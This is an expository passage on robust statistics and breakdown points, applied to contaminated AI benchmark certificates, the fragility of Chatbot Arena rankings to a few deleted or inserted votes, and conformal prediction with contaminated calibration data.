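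*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition of a breakdown point for what data can identify, rather than for an estimator. It is roughly the largest error share at which the bounds still exclude the extremes of the possible range. For an upper bound on a failure rate, this breakdown point is the same under both models, because q/(1−ε) and q+ε both reach 100% at ε = 1−q, or about 99.9% for the all-pass record. The models' breakdown points differ only when the bound must stay below a stricter required level, such as 1%.

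Horowitz and Manski also differ from robust statistics in what they hold fixed. They start from the recorded distribution and ask which clean distributions could have produced it, whereas a classical breakdown point starts from a fixed clean distribution, before anyone has seen any data. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that even the mean then has useful bounds for any contamination below 100%, although its breakdown point is zero. In Huber's model, the bounds are the mean of the lowest 1−ε share of the data and the mean of the highest 1−ε share. If one fifth of the earlier measurements (11, 12, 14, 15 and 18) may be contaminated, then, ignoring sampling error, the clean mean must lie between 13 (leaving out 18) and 14.75 (leaving out 11).

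### Which model fits leaked test items

Test items often leak into the training data of language models, and a model may then pass them from memory, so leakage mostly turns failures into passes. The clean failure rate is the rate at which the model would have failed the same kind of items if it had not seen them. Leakage counts as either contaminated or corrupted sampling, depending on whether the leaked items would otherwise have been as hard for the model as the rest.

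If leakage is unrelated to difficulty, the unleaked items are a fair sample and Huber's bound applies. In that case, even if half of the 3,000 items leaked, the bound on the failure rate only doubles, to 0.2%. But if leakage is concentrated among items that the model would otherwise have failed, 30 leaked items are enough to raise the bound above 1%.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a mixture of the first kind. Each sampled item was exposed in training with probability α, and exposed and unexposed items each have their own distribution of outcomes. These distributions must not change with α, which rules out spillover, where training on some test items changes the model's answers to the rest. The clean part of this mixture describes only the unexposed items, so to extend the bound to all items, an evaluator must also assume that the unexposed items are no easier than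 the exposed ones.

That assumption may fail. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that popular benchmarks become more exposed through repeated fine-tuning, mixed datasets and copies on the web, so a moderate overall leak can be much heavier in popular subsets. If some items are popular because they are hard for models, the leak hides the failures that the evaluator is looking for.

When a whole benchmark file leaks, a problem's difficulty doesn't affect whether it leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 of the coding benchmark HumanEval when asked to solve it, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. Huber's model may suit such a leak, but ε could be close to 1, and then even Huber's bound is weak. At 99% leakage, 3,000 passes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

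Measuring ε is hard too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts an item as leaked only if the model's output reproduces the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. This strict rule avoids false alarms, but it gives a minimum for ε rather than the maximum the bounds need. Removing exact copies of the test items from the training data doesn't give a maximum either. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain and still point to the answer.

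Rewording the test items gives more direct evidence. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model with the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the item should do better on the original. The difference, pooled over many models, indicates which items have leaked. An evaluator could then check whether those items are harder than the rest, which decides between the two bounds. Without this check, the corrupted-sampling bound is the safer choice for a certificate.

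### When nobody knows ε

All these bounds require an upper limit on ε. Horowitz and Manski argue that robust statistics always assumes one, at least implicitly, because a breakdown point is useful only if you know whether the error share is below it. They cite a 1986 textbook by Hampel and colleagues, which says that routine data typically contain 1–10% gross errors. Error shares in this range don't harm the all-pass certificate under contaminated sampling, but they ruin it under corrupted sampling.

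The contamination rate ε cannot generally be estimated from the data. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose 10% of the recorded results are failures. They could come from a system that fails 10% of the time, tested on clean data, or from a perfect system with 10% contamination, all of it failures. Both cases produce the same distribution of results, so no sample size can distinguish them. Any valid confidence interval must therefore contain both 0 and 10%, unless the evaluator can rule out contamination as high as 10%.

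An all-pass record escapes this problem because Huber's adversary cannot remove failures. If the clean system failed at any rate p above zero, the mixture would also produce failures, at a rate of at least (1−ε)p. A distribution with no failures at all is therefore possible only if p = 0, whatever ε is. In a finite sample, Cho and colleagues assume only that ε is below one half and give the interval

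[0, 4 log(2/α)/n],

which covers the true failure rate with probability at least 1−α. (Logarithms here are natural.) For 3,000 passes and α = 5%, its upper end is 0.49%, about five times the bound for clean data.

Most of that factor comes from constants chosen for convenience. If ε is below one half, each recorded case fails with probability at least p/2, so an upper bound on p need only be twice the usual one, or 0.2% for the all-pass record. The same doubling works for any number of failures. With 3 failures in 3,000 cases, the 95% upper bound rises from 0.26% to 0.52%, and with 300 failures it rises from 10.9% to 21.9%. The lower bound changes more, dropping to zero even with 300 failures. A safety certificate usually needs only the upper bound, so in Huber's model an unknown ε below one half doubles the failure rate it can certify. In the total variation ball, knowing only that ε is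 below one half would make the certificate useless, because an all-pass record would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 50%.

The two-sided problem also becomes easier when each observation is a count of failures in m trials instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose each group has 100 trials. A system that fails 10% of the time almost never has a group with no failures, whereas a perfect system with 10% of its groups contaminated has no failures in at least 90% of them. The shape of the counts now separates the two explanations. For failure rates away from 0 and 1, Cho and colleagues find that the best interval has length of order

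(1/√m)(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)) + 1/m,

where n is the number of groups. This works only if contamination strikes whole groups and every clean group has the same failure rate. An adversary who alters a few trials in every group leaves no clean groups to compare.

### The price for a normal mean

The bracket in that formula comes from the normal distribution. For a normal mean with variance 1, the known-ε interval around the median has length of order 1/√n + ε. If the statistician knows only that ε is at most 5%, Luo and Gao prove that the best possible length is of order

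1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

The loss remains even if the data are clean. At ε = 0 the second term vanishes, but the first is still far larger than 1/√n. For a million observations, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/√log n is 0.27. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many observations, but halving 1/√log n requires increasing the sample from n to n⁴, which here means from a million to 10²⁴.

The proof compares two explanations of the same data. In one, every observation is clean and the mean is 0. In the other, the mean is r and 5% of the observations are contaminated. For the second to look exactly like the first, the contamination must have the density

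20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r),

where φ is the standard normal density. This expression becomes negative far out in the right tail, where the shifted curve φ(x−r) exceeds φ(x) by more than a factor of 20/19. It does so only beyond about x = 0.051/r. The largest of n normal observations lies at around √(2 log n), or 5.3 for a million, so if r is below about 0.01 the sample almost certainly contains nothing from the region where the two explanations differ. A million clean observations therefore cannot rule out a shift of 0.01, ten times the usual standard error.

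When ε is unknown, all the evidence about the mean comes from the extreme tails, so the result depends heavily on their shape. The Laplace distribution has density proportional to e^(−|x|), and shifting it by r never changes the density by more than a factor of e^r. If r is at most 0.051, the construction above works everywhere, so even unlimited clean Laplace data cannot rule out a shift of that size. The same is true of Student's t distributions, whose tails are heavier still. By contrast, for clean data uniform on an interval of known length, Luo and Gao find that the optimal confidence interval has length of order 1/n + ε, because the sharp edges of the distribution locate the mean precisely. When ε is known, the normal, Laplace and t distributions all allow confidence intervals of the same order of length, 1/√n + ε.

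Luo and Gao also give an explicit interval that attains the optimal order without using ε. It combines sample quantiles at many levels, each of which gives a valid one-sided bound on the mean. The interval is very wide at practical sample sizes. On a million clean observations, its length is about 0.9 standard deviations, while the interval around the median with ε set to its cap of 5% is also valid and has a length of only 0.14 standard deviations.

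The cap itself is worth more than the adaptation. In a refined version, Luo and Gao show that on clean data the best length is of order

1/√n + ε_max/√log(nε_max² + e),

where ε_max is the known cap and e is the usual constant, 2.718. If ε_max is 1/√n, an unknown ε costs nothing beyond a constant factor. For 3,000 observations, that would mean showing by other means, such as an audit of how the data were collected, that contamination is below about 1.8%.

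Two further changes to the assumptions remove even the slow improvement with sample size. In the total variation ball with a cap of 5%, a normal distribution with mean 0.125 lies within the permitted distance of one with mean 0. The adversary can turn one into the other exactly, so no valid interval can shrink towards zero length. Luo and Gao prove that the same holds in Huber's model if the statistician knows the variance only to within a constant factor. This is because contamination can hide a small change in spread together with a shift in the mean.

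### Why estimation pays no such price

A point estimate only has to be close to the truth, while a confidence interval also has to bound the estimation error. The median can be computed without knowing ε. Its error is of order 1/√n + ε for any ε, so it is more accurate when the data are cleaner, even though the statistician cannot prove that it is.

The same holds in the example with 10% failures, where an estimate of 10% is exactly right if the data are clean and wrong by ten percentage points if the system is perfect and 10% of the data are contaminated. In both cases the error is no larger than ε, which is the best possible. Cho and colleagues prove more generally that an estimator of a binomial proportion can reach the optimal order of error without knowing ε.

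Lepski's method is a general remedy for estimators that do need ε as an input. The statistician computes an estimate for each of several assumed contamination levels, then keeps the estimate for the lowest level at which it agrees, within the expected error, with the estimates for all the higher levels. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) points out that confidence intervals have no such general remedy. Agreement between the estimates suggests that contamination has done little harm, but does not prove that contamination is low. In the 10% example, every reasonable estimate could be 10% while the true rate is zero.

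### Other kinds of data

Work since 2025 has asked how far this price depends on Huber's adversary and on the kind of data.

In their 2026 paper on confidence sets, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the smallest possible diameter in d dimensions is of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). Their optimal set combines one-dimensional bounds in every direction, so it is infeasible to compute when d is large. They also give evidence that this computational difficulty is unavoidable. If an algorithm uses the data only through estimated averages, reaching a diameter of 1/√m requires either exponentially many averages or accuracy that needs about d^m observations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the diameter multiplies m by four. They give an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. By contrast, a polynomial-time method can estimate the mean with the optimal order of error without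 knowing ε.

Wang and colleagues study a weaker adversary, who acts before measurement and so can cause only the mean-shift contamination of the previous section. For example, a few cells of the wrong type may get into a sequencing sample, but the laboratory still measures every cell properly. When the data are clean and the variance is known, not knowing ε lengthens the best interval from order n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/4), or from 0.001 to 0.03 for a million observations, which is a large loss but much smaller than in Huber's model. If the variance is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.18. Wang and colleagues prove that no interval valid under all Huber contamination can reach the shorter length when the contamination is only a mean shift, so the analyst has to assume the weaker adversary in advance.

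Missing data are a form of suppression that the evaluator can see. If 30 of 3,000 test cases returned no result and the rest passed, the evaluator can count all 30 as failures and report a bound of 1.35% without guessing ε. Estimating a mean is harder, because a missing measurement has no worst value to fill in. In *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026) suppose that some normal observations go missing at random and others go missing for reasons that may depend on their values. If a constant share is missing at random and the statistician knows this, the interval length is of order 1/√n. If the statistician does not know how the missing share divides between the two kinds, the length rises to order 1/√log n, even if all the missing observations are in fact missing at random. The interval stays finite even when most of the data are missing.

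Not knowing the contamination share does not always make a confidence interval much longer, however. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) considers a regression y = βx + z in which an unknown share ε of the noise terms z is arbitrary, but the predictors x are clean and independent of the noise. Its interval for β has length of order 1/(√n(1−ε)), which is the best possible order even when ε is known. At 50% contamination, the interval is about twice as long as on clean data.

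The method tests each candidate slope separately. For a candidate b, it computes the residual bx − y for every observation, squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 so that no outlier dominates, multiplies it by x, and averages the results. At the true slope, the residual is −z, which is independent of x. If x is symmetric about zero, the products therefore average out to zero whatever the distribution of the contaminated noise, with a random error of order 1/√n whose size does not depend on ε. If x is not symmetric, taking differences between pairs of observations makes it so. The interval consists of the slopes whose average is close enough to zero. An adversary without access to x cannot push the slope consistently in one direction, even if all the outliers are positive. If the adversary can contaminate x as well, the best possible error for a single predictor is again of order 1/√n + ε,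 and more data does not remove the ε term.

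## Rankings of language models that a few votes can reverse

A claim that one language model beats another is also a performance guarantee, and its breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that can reverse it. An analyst can measure this on real data by finding the fewest data points whose deletion would reverse the ranking.

Suppose 10,000 people compare answers from models A and B, and A wins by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The standard error of this 200-vote lead is about √10,000 = 100, so A leads by two standard errors, which analysts usually count as significant. But deleting 201 of A's wins puts B ahead by 4,900 votes to 4,899, so the breakdown point is about 2%.

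Deleting votes shows what contamination could have done. If an adversary had added those 201 votes for A, B would lead among the clean votes. Horowitz and Manski's bound for contaminated sampling gives the same result. With a recorded win rate of 51%, the clean win rate could be as low as (51% − ε)/(1 − ε), which reaches one half at ε = 2%. Under replacement contamination, about 1% is enough, because changing a win for B into a win for A shifts the lead by two votes.

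A larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the share of votes needed to reverse the ranking. The figures below assume that A keeps winning 51% of the time.

| Votes | Net lead | Lead in standard errors | Deletions that reverse it | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2 | 201 | 2.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 20,001 | 2.00% |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200 | 2,000,001 | 2.00% |

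The standard error measures how much the result would vary between random samples. Deleting 201 of the 10,000 votes at random would typically change the lead by about 14 votes, so the standard error gives little idea of how much deleting chosen votes can change it. In larger samples, smaller percentage leads are significant. A lead of two standard errors is 2√n votes, so with a million votes a lead of 0.2% is significant, and deleting just over 0.2% of the votes can reverse it.

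### Finding the most influential data

In most analyses some data points matter more than others, and trying every possible deletion takes too long. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that checking every set of four points in a sample of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. They propose an approximation:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1 and run the analysis. Then use calculus to find how fast the result changes as each point's weight changes. This rate is the point's influence score.
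2. Sort the points by influence score.
3. Starting with the most influential, add up the scores until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
4. Delete those points and rerun the analysis.

In the example with two models, each vote for A scores +1 and each vote for B scores −1, so the average is 0.02. Each vote for A has an influence score of (1 − 0.02)/10,000 = 0.000098, and the method predicts that 205 deletions will make the average negative. The true number is 201. The prediction is slightly too high because the method ignores the fact that each deletion reduces the total number of votes. If the rerun in the last step reverses the conclusion, that proves the conclusion is fragile, even if the approximation was rough.

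Broderick and colleagues also explain why more data does not help. Let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the noise, scaled so that the standard error is σ/√n. Deleting a share α of the data reverses the conclusion, to a good approximation for small α, when

Δ/σ ≤ T(α),

where T(α) depends on the shape of the distribution of influence scores. An ordinary 95% confidence interval fails to rule out the same change when Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√n. The second threshold goes to zero as n grows, while the first usually settles at a positive constant. If the influence scores are normally distributed, T(1%) is about 0.027. Above roughly 5,400 observations, some effects are therefore statistically significant even though deleting 1% of the data can reverse them. This can happen with a correct model and no outliers.

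Real studies can be far more fragile. In a Mexican trial of microcredit with about 16,500 households, Broderick and colleagues found that deleting one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from negative to positive, although neither estimate was statistically significant. Deleting 15 households produced a significant positive effect. In a study of Oregon's Medicaid lottery, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01, yet deleting about 0.5% of the sample reversed the sign of most of them. Other results they examined withstood deletions of 5% or 10%.

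### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a public platform where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives the stronger model about a 95% chance. The platform fits the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Unexpected results influence the scores most. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win would have pushed it up.

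In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the influence method to this ranking. To test the top place, they compared the leader with each rival, starting with the closest, and looked for the votes that most influenced the gap between their scores. They then deleted those votes and refitted every score. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

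The data come from several platforms and mostly concern models of the GPT-4 era. The table gives the number of deletions that changed the top place, first for rankings by score alone and then for rankings that allow for confidence intervals. In the second kind, models with overlapping intervals can share first place, and any model joining or leaving that group counts as a change.

| Platform | Judges | Votes | Deletions, scores alone | Deletions, with intervals |
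|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | language model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

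In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model, a preview version of GPT-4, lost to the much weaker Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing those votes moved it into first place, ahead of another GPT-4 preview. One prompt was a question about how to package Python code, and the other was a request for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it chose the GPT-4 answer both times. Deleting three votes was enough to change the top five, and deleting one was enough to change the top ten.

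MT-bench's ranking was the most stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert human judges, who are mostly graduate students. The small number of models may also explain part of the difference. MT-bench compares only six, so the average model takes part in a third of all votes. On a platform with 45 models that share is below 5%, so reversing the same lead in a model's own matches takes a much smaller share of all votes. Whether the judges were people or language models made no consistent difference to stability.

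### Near-ties

One objection is that two nearly equal models should swap places easily. A control experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader changed only on Chatbot Arena with human judges, in 23 of the 100 trials. Random deletion of 1% shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a gap that reverses this often must be only about 0.07 standard errors. The two GPT-4 models were practically tied, and the platform should not have ranked one above the other on this evidence.

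Near-ties do not explain all of the fragility. After removing every match of the second-placed model, Huang and colleagues still needed only 38 deletions to change the leader. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised this to 63, or about 0.1% of the original votes. On Webdev Arena, one model held first place alone even when the ranking allowed for confidence intervals, but deleting 1.5% of the votes ended its sole lead. That share is close to the 2% that could reverse a significant lead in the invented example above.

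Basketball rankings are similarly fragile. Deleting 17 of the 109,892 NBA games in a historical record changed the top team. Fragility doesn't imply that anyone tampered with the data, because the test finds which votes a conclusion depends on, whatever the voters' motives. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it.

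That advice matters for leaderboards because their voters are not a random sample of users. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the Arena data don't identify voters, and one person may have cast several votes. If so, standard errors that treat the votes as independent can be too small, and the few votes that decide a ranking may all reflect one person's taste.

### Inserted votes

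Someone could also manipulate a ranking deliberately. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes and found that inserting hundreds of votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's rank. They had warned the platform in September 2024, and ran the experiments offline to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

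In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), inserting 126 votes into a simulated leaderboard raised a low-ranked model with 2,443 votes by one place, and inserting 1,246 raised it by fifty. The inserted votes made up about 5% and a third of the model's resulting totals, so its record was far more contaminated than the leaderboard as a whole. An attacker would need many more interactions than votes, because the platform chooses which models appear. Min and colleagues estimate that an attacker who votes only when the target model appears would need over 10,000 interactions to raise it one place, and note that daily voting limits could deter this.

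*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting, strategic entry of models and strategic choice of prompts on LMArena data, and found that all three could still manipulate the ranking. The full leaderboard has more data than the study used, so changing its ranking would probably take more manipulated votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that removing an influential model can reorder much of the ranking, so a platform may change the order of the remaining models by retiring an old one.

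### When fragility is a warning sign

Deleting the worst possible set of points always changes an estimate somewhat, so an analyst needs to know how much change to expect from ordinary data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) gives a theoretical answer for least-squares regression, which fits a line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the observations are independent and extreme values are rare, then under mild conditions an adversary cannot move the fit far by deleting a share of the sample that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, whichever points are chosen. Deleting a fixed share can move the fit far, as in the 2% example.

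If deleting a handful of points among thousands reverses a clear effect, the data may have extreme values or dependent observations. Azar and colleagues found both in datasets that had failed earlier checks. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, many of the influential households had consumption 5 or 10 standard deviations above average. In a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate economic growth, the influential observations came from a few countries and years. After a refit with Huber's loss function, which limits the influence of large errors, reversing the cash-transfer results took roughly two to six times as many deletions, and reversing the growth result took over 50% more.

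Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, address the same concern with a hypothesis test for linear regression. They set aside the most influential set, split the remaining data into blocks and find the largest influence in each. From these values they estimate how large the maximum would be under ordinary sampling variation, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a set as influential as the one observed. The test distinguishes a conclusion that depends on unusual data from one that is fragile only because the effect is small.

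### Certifying that no smaller set exists

The influence method can also make a conclusion look more robust than it is, because it may miss a smaller decisive set. Suppose two outliers lie close together, far from the rest of the data. Deleting either one barely moves a regression line, because the other holds it in place, so both get low influence scores. Deleting both can move the line a lot. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, show that this effect, known as masking, can make many of the available approximations fail, even with a single predictor. The only method that passed all their tests was a greedy one, which deletes one point, reruns the analysis and repeats.

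But no search of this kind can prove that a smaller set does not exist. That requires a lower bound on the number of deletions. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gave the first efficient methods with provable guarantees for linear regressions with few predictors. On Boston housing data, these methods certified that some conclusions would survive the deletion of even a majority of the sample. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) used exact optimisation to find smaller decisive sets, but ruling out such sets remained difficult in three or more dimensions.

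Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, extended certification to datasets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of observations. Their lower bounds on the breakdown point are valid for any dataset, but how close they come to it depends on the data. The smallest sets that search methods have found give an upper bound.

| Conclusion | Observations | Deletions certainly needed | Deletions known to be enough |
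|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships exaggerate growth | 3,895 | 29 (0.7%) | 110 (2.8%) |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, one period | 4,543 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Cash transfers, poor households, one period | 10,368 | 178 (1.7%) | 555 (5.4%) |
| Medicaid, days without impairment | 21,881 | 21 (0.1%) | 72 (0.3%) |

The two limits are equal for the non-poor households, so the breakdown point is exactly five observations. In the other cases, the limits differ by a factor of three or four.

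These certificates do not cover the Bradley–Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe linear regression as a stepping stone to such models. Without a certificate, the leaderboard figures are only upper limits on the breakdown point. Two deletions are enough on Chatbot Arena, but a set smaller than the 92 found for MT-bench may exist.

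## Prediction sets calibrated on contaminated data

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a prediction set, a range or list of answers that includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The cutoff for including an answer is calculated from a sample of examples with known answers. If part of that sample is contaminated, the set may exclude the true answer too often or become too large to be useful, and these two failures have very different breakdown points.

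### How split conformal prediction works

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the early 2000s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Take n further examples, the calibration data, and give each a score for how badly the model did on it. For numerical predictions the usual score is the absolute error. For classification it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
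3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. This is roughly the (1−α) quantile.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

Suppose a model predicts journey times, α is 10%, and there are 999 calibration journeys. The cutoff is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 8 minutes and the model predicts 30 minutes for a new journey, the interval runs from 22 to 38 minutes.

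The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α, for any model, however poor, and any sample size. This guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The score of the new journey is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. If there are no ties, coverage is also below 1−α+1/(n+1), so the sets are not much larger than necessary.

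Coverage can fall well below its target when exchangeability fails. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) tested full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate answer instead of holding data back. On Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, sets with a target of 90% covered 85.2% of outcomes. Randomly shuffling the time order, which restores exchangeability, raised coverage to 89.9%. In a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, sets based on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone covered only 74.3% of the results in the other 1,957 counties.

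### How low scores reduce coverage

Now let the calibration data come from the Huber mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, while the new example comes from P. (If the inputs in use also shift, for instance within a ball in the Prokhorov distance that Hampel used, the cutoff needs a different correction.)

A short argument gives the lowest possible coverage. Imagine for a moment that the new example came from the mixture too. It would then be exchangeable with the calibration data, and the set would cover it with probability at least 1−α. That probability is an average over clean examples, which the set covers with some probability C, and bad examples, which it covers with probability at most 1. Therefore

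(1−ε)C + ε ≥ 1−α, which gives 1−C ≤ α/(1−ε).

The miss rate on clean examples can rise from α to at most α/(1−ε). With α = 10% and ε = 5%, coverage is at least about 89.5%. Barber and colleagues prove this bound for both split and full conformal prediction and allow the contaminating distribution to differ from one data point to the next.

With a large sample, an adversary can get as close to this bound as they like by adding only examples that the model predicts perfectly. Their scores of zero fill the bottom of the sorted list and lower the cutoff. Adding easy cases also diluted the failures in a contaminated test set, and the attack is just as weak here. Coverage is at least 88.9% at 10% contamination and 80% at 50%, and the bound becomes vacuous only at 90%. If the required coverage is 85%, the guarantee breaks down when a third of the calibration data is contaminated.

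In the total variation ball, an adversary can also remove high scores, so the miss rate can reach α+ε. The difference matters most when α is small. With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the miss rate is at most 1.05% under Huber contamination but can reach 6% in the ball.

Barber and colleagues also give an additive bound for independent data that need not come from a mixture. If every calibration point's distribution is within ε of the clean one in total variation, the miss rate is at most α+2ε. This bound is looser than α+ε because it allows each point to have a different distribution. It is still useful when the multiplicative bound is vacuous, as in the earlier example of a uniform distribution with its lowest values removed.

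The election result shows that Huber contamination is mild compared with a change of population. To bring coverage down to 74.3%, 61% of the calibration data would have to be contaminated.

### How high scores lengthen the interval

An adversary who wants to make the sets useless adds high scores instead. If all the bad scores lie above the cutoff q, everything below it is clean. Write F(q) for the share of clean scores at or below q. With unlimited data,

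(1−ε)F(q) = 1−α, which gives F(q) = (1−α)/(1−ε).

At 5% contamination, the cutoff moves from the 90% quantile of the clean scores to the 94.7% quantile. Moving the bad scores further out has no additional effect, as with the median. But once ε reaches α, clean scores no longer fill the lowest 1−α of the list, so the cutoff has to be a bad score, which the adversary can make as large as they want. In the example with 999 journeys, 99 huge errors leave the cutoff at the largest of the 900 clean errors, while 100 huge errors let it grow without limit.

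The table shows both failures for a target of 90%, when the clean errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the sample is unlimited.

| ε | Lowest coverage | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 1% | 89.9% | 3.28 | 3.38 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 9% | 89.0% | 3.20 | 5.09 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 3.19 | infinite |
| 50% | 80% | 2.56 | infinite |

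At 5% contamination, an adversary can shorten the interval by less than 2% but lengthen it by 18%. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) proves that the quantiles behind these figures are the exact worst cases, and that α is the exact breakdown point of the length when clean errors have no upper limit. The same procedure therefore has two breakdown points: at a target of 90%, its coverage guarantee becomes vacuous at 90% contamination, and its length becomes unbounded at 10%. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot produce an infinite set, but its set can contain every label, which is equally uninformative.

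An infinitely long interval always contains the true value, so an evaluator who reports only coverage would record 100% and might mistake this failure for a success.

An earlier bound on the change in set size is much looser. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) bound the change in the expected cutoff by a multiplier times ε times the Wasserstein distance between clean and bad scores. This is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, and it grows without limit as the bad scores move away, even when ε is far below α. Zhang and colleagues add that the multiplier grows with the square root of the sample size.

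### Using a stricter cutoff

If ε is known, the evaluator can restore the original coverage by running the procedure at the stricter miss rate α(1−ε) instead of α. The miss rate on clean examples is then at most α(1−ε)/(1−ε) = α. For 90% coverage with 5% contamination, the evaluator uses a miss rate of 9.5% instead of 10%. With the normal errors above, this lengthens the interval on clean data only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.34.

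Zhang and colleagues prove that no weaker correction works in general. For any miss rate above α(1−ε), they construct clean and contaminating distributions for which coverage on clean examples falls below 1−α once the calibration sample is large enough. In their example, the clean errors are normally distributed and every contaminating score is zero.

A stricter cutoff makes the length easier to attack, however. The length breaks down when the bad share reaches the miss rate that the procedure uses. After the correction, this happens when

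ε = α(1−ε), which gives ε = α/(1+α).

For α = 10%, that is about 9.1% instead of 10%. The corrected intervals can already be long just below that point. At 9% contamination, the longest interval for normal errors has length 6.53, compared with 5.09 without the correction.

More generally, the evaluator can trade one kind of tolerance for the other.

| Miss rate used to set the cutoff | Coverage stays at 90% or more for ε up to | Length can become infinite at ε of |
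|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 9.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |

An evaluator who knows only that ε is below one half can use a miss rate of 5%. Coverage is then safe, but corrupting 5% of the data is enough to make the intervals useless.

No other way of choosing a cutoff from the scores alone can keep both guarantees beyond 9.1% contamination, unless the evaluator assumes something about the shape of the clean scores. Suppose that slightly more than 9.1% of the recorded scores are huge. They could all be contamination, or the contamination could be among the low scores, in which case the huge scores are genuine and make up slightly more than 9.1/90.9 = 10% of the clean data. A set with 90% coverage must then include some of them. Since both explanations produce the same scores, a valid procedure has to output a huge interval. In the total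 variation ball, the adversary can also remove genuine high scores, so the corrected miss rate is α−ε and the length breaks down when ε = α−ε, which is 5% for a 90% target.

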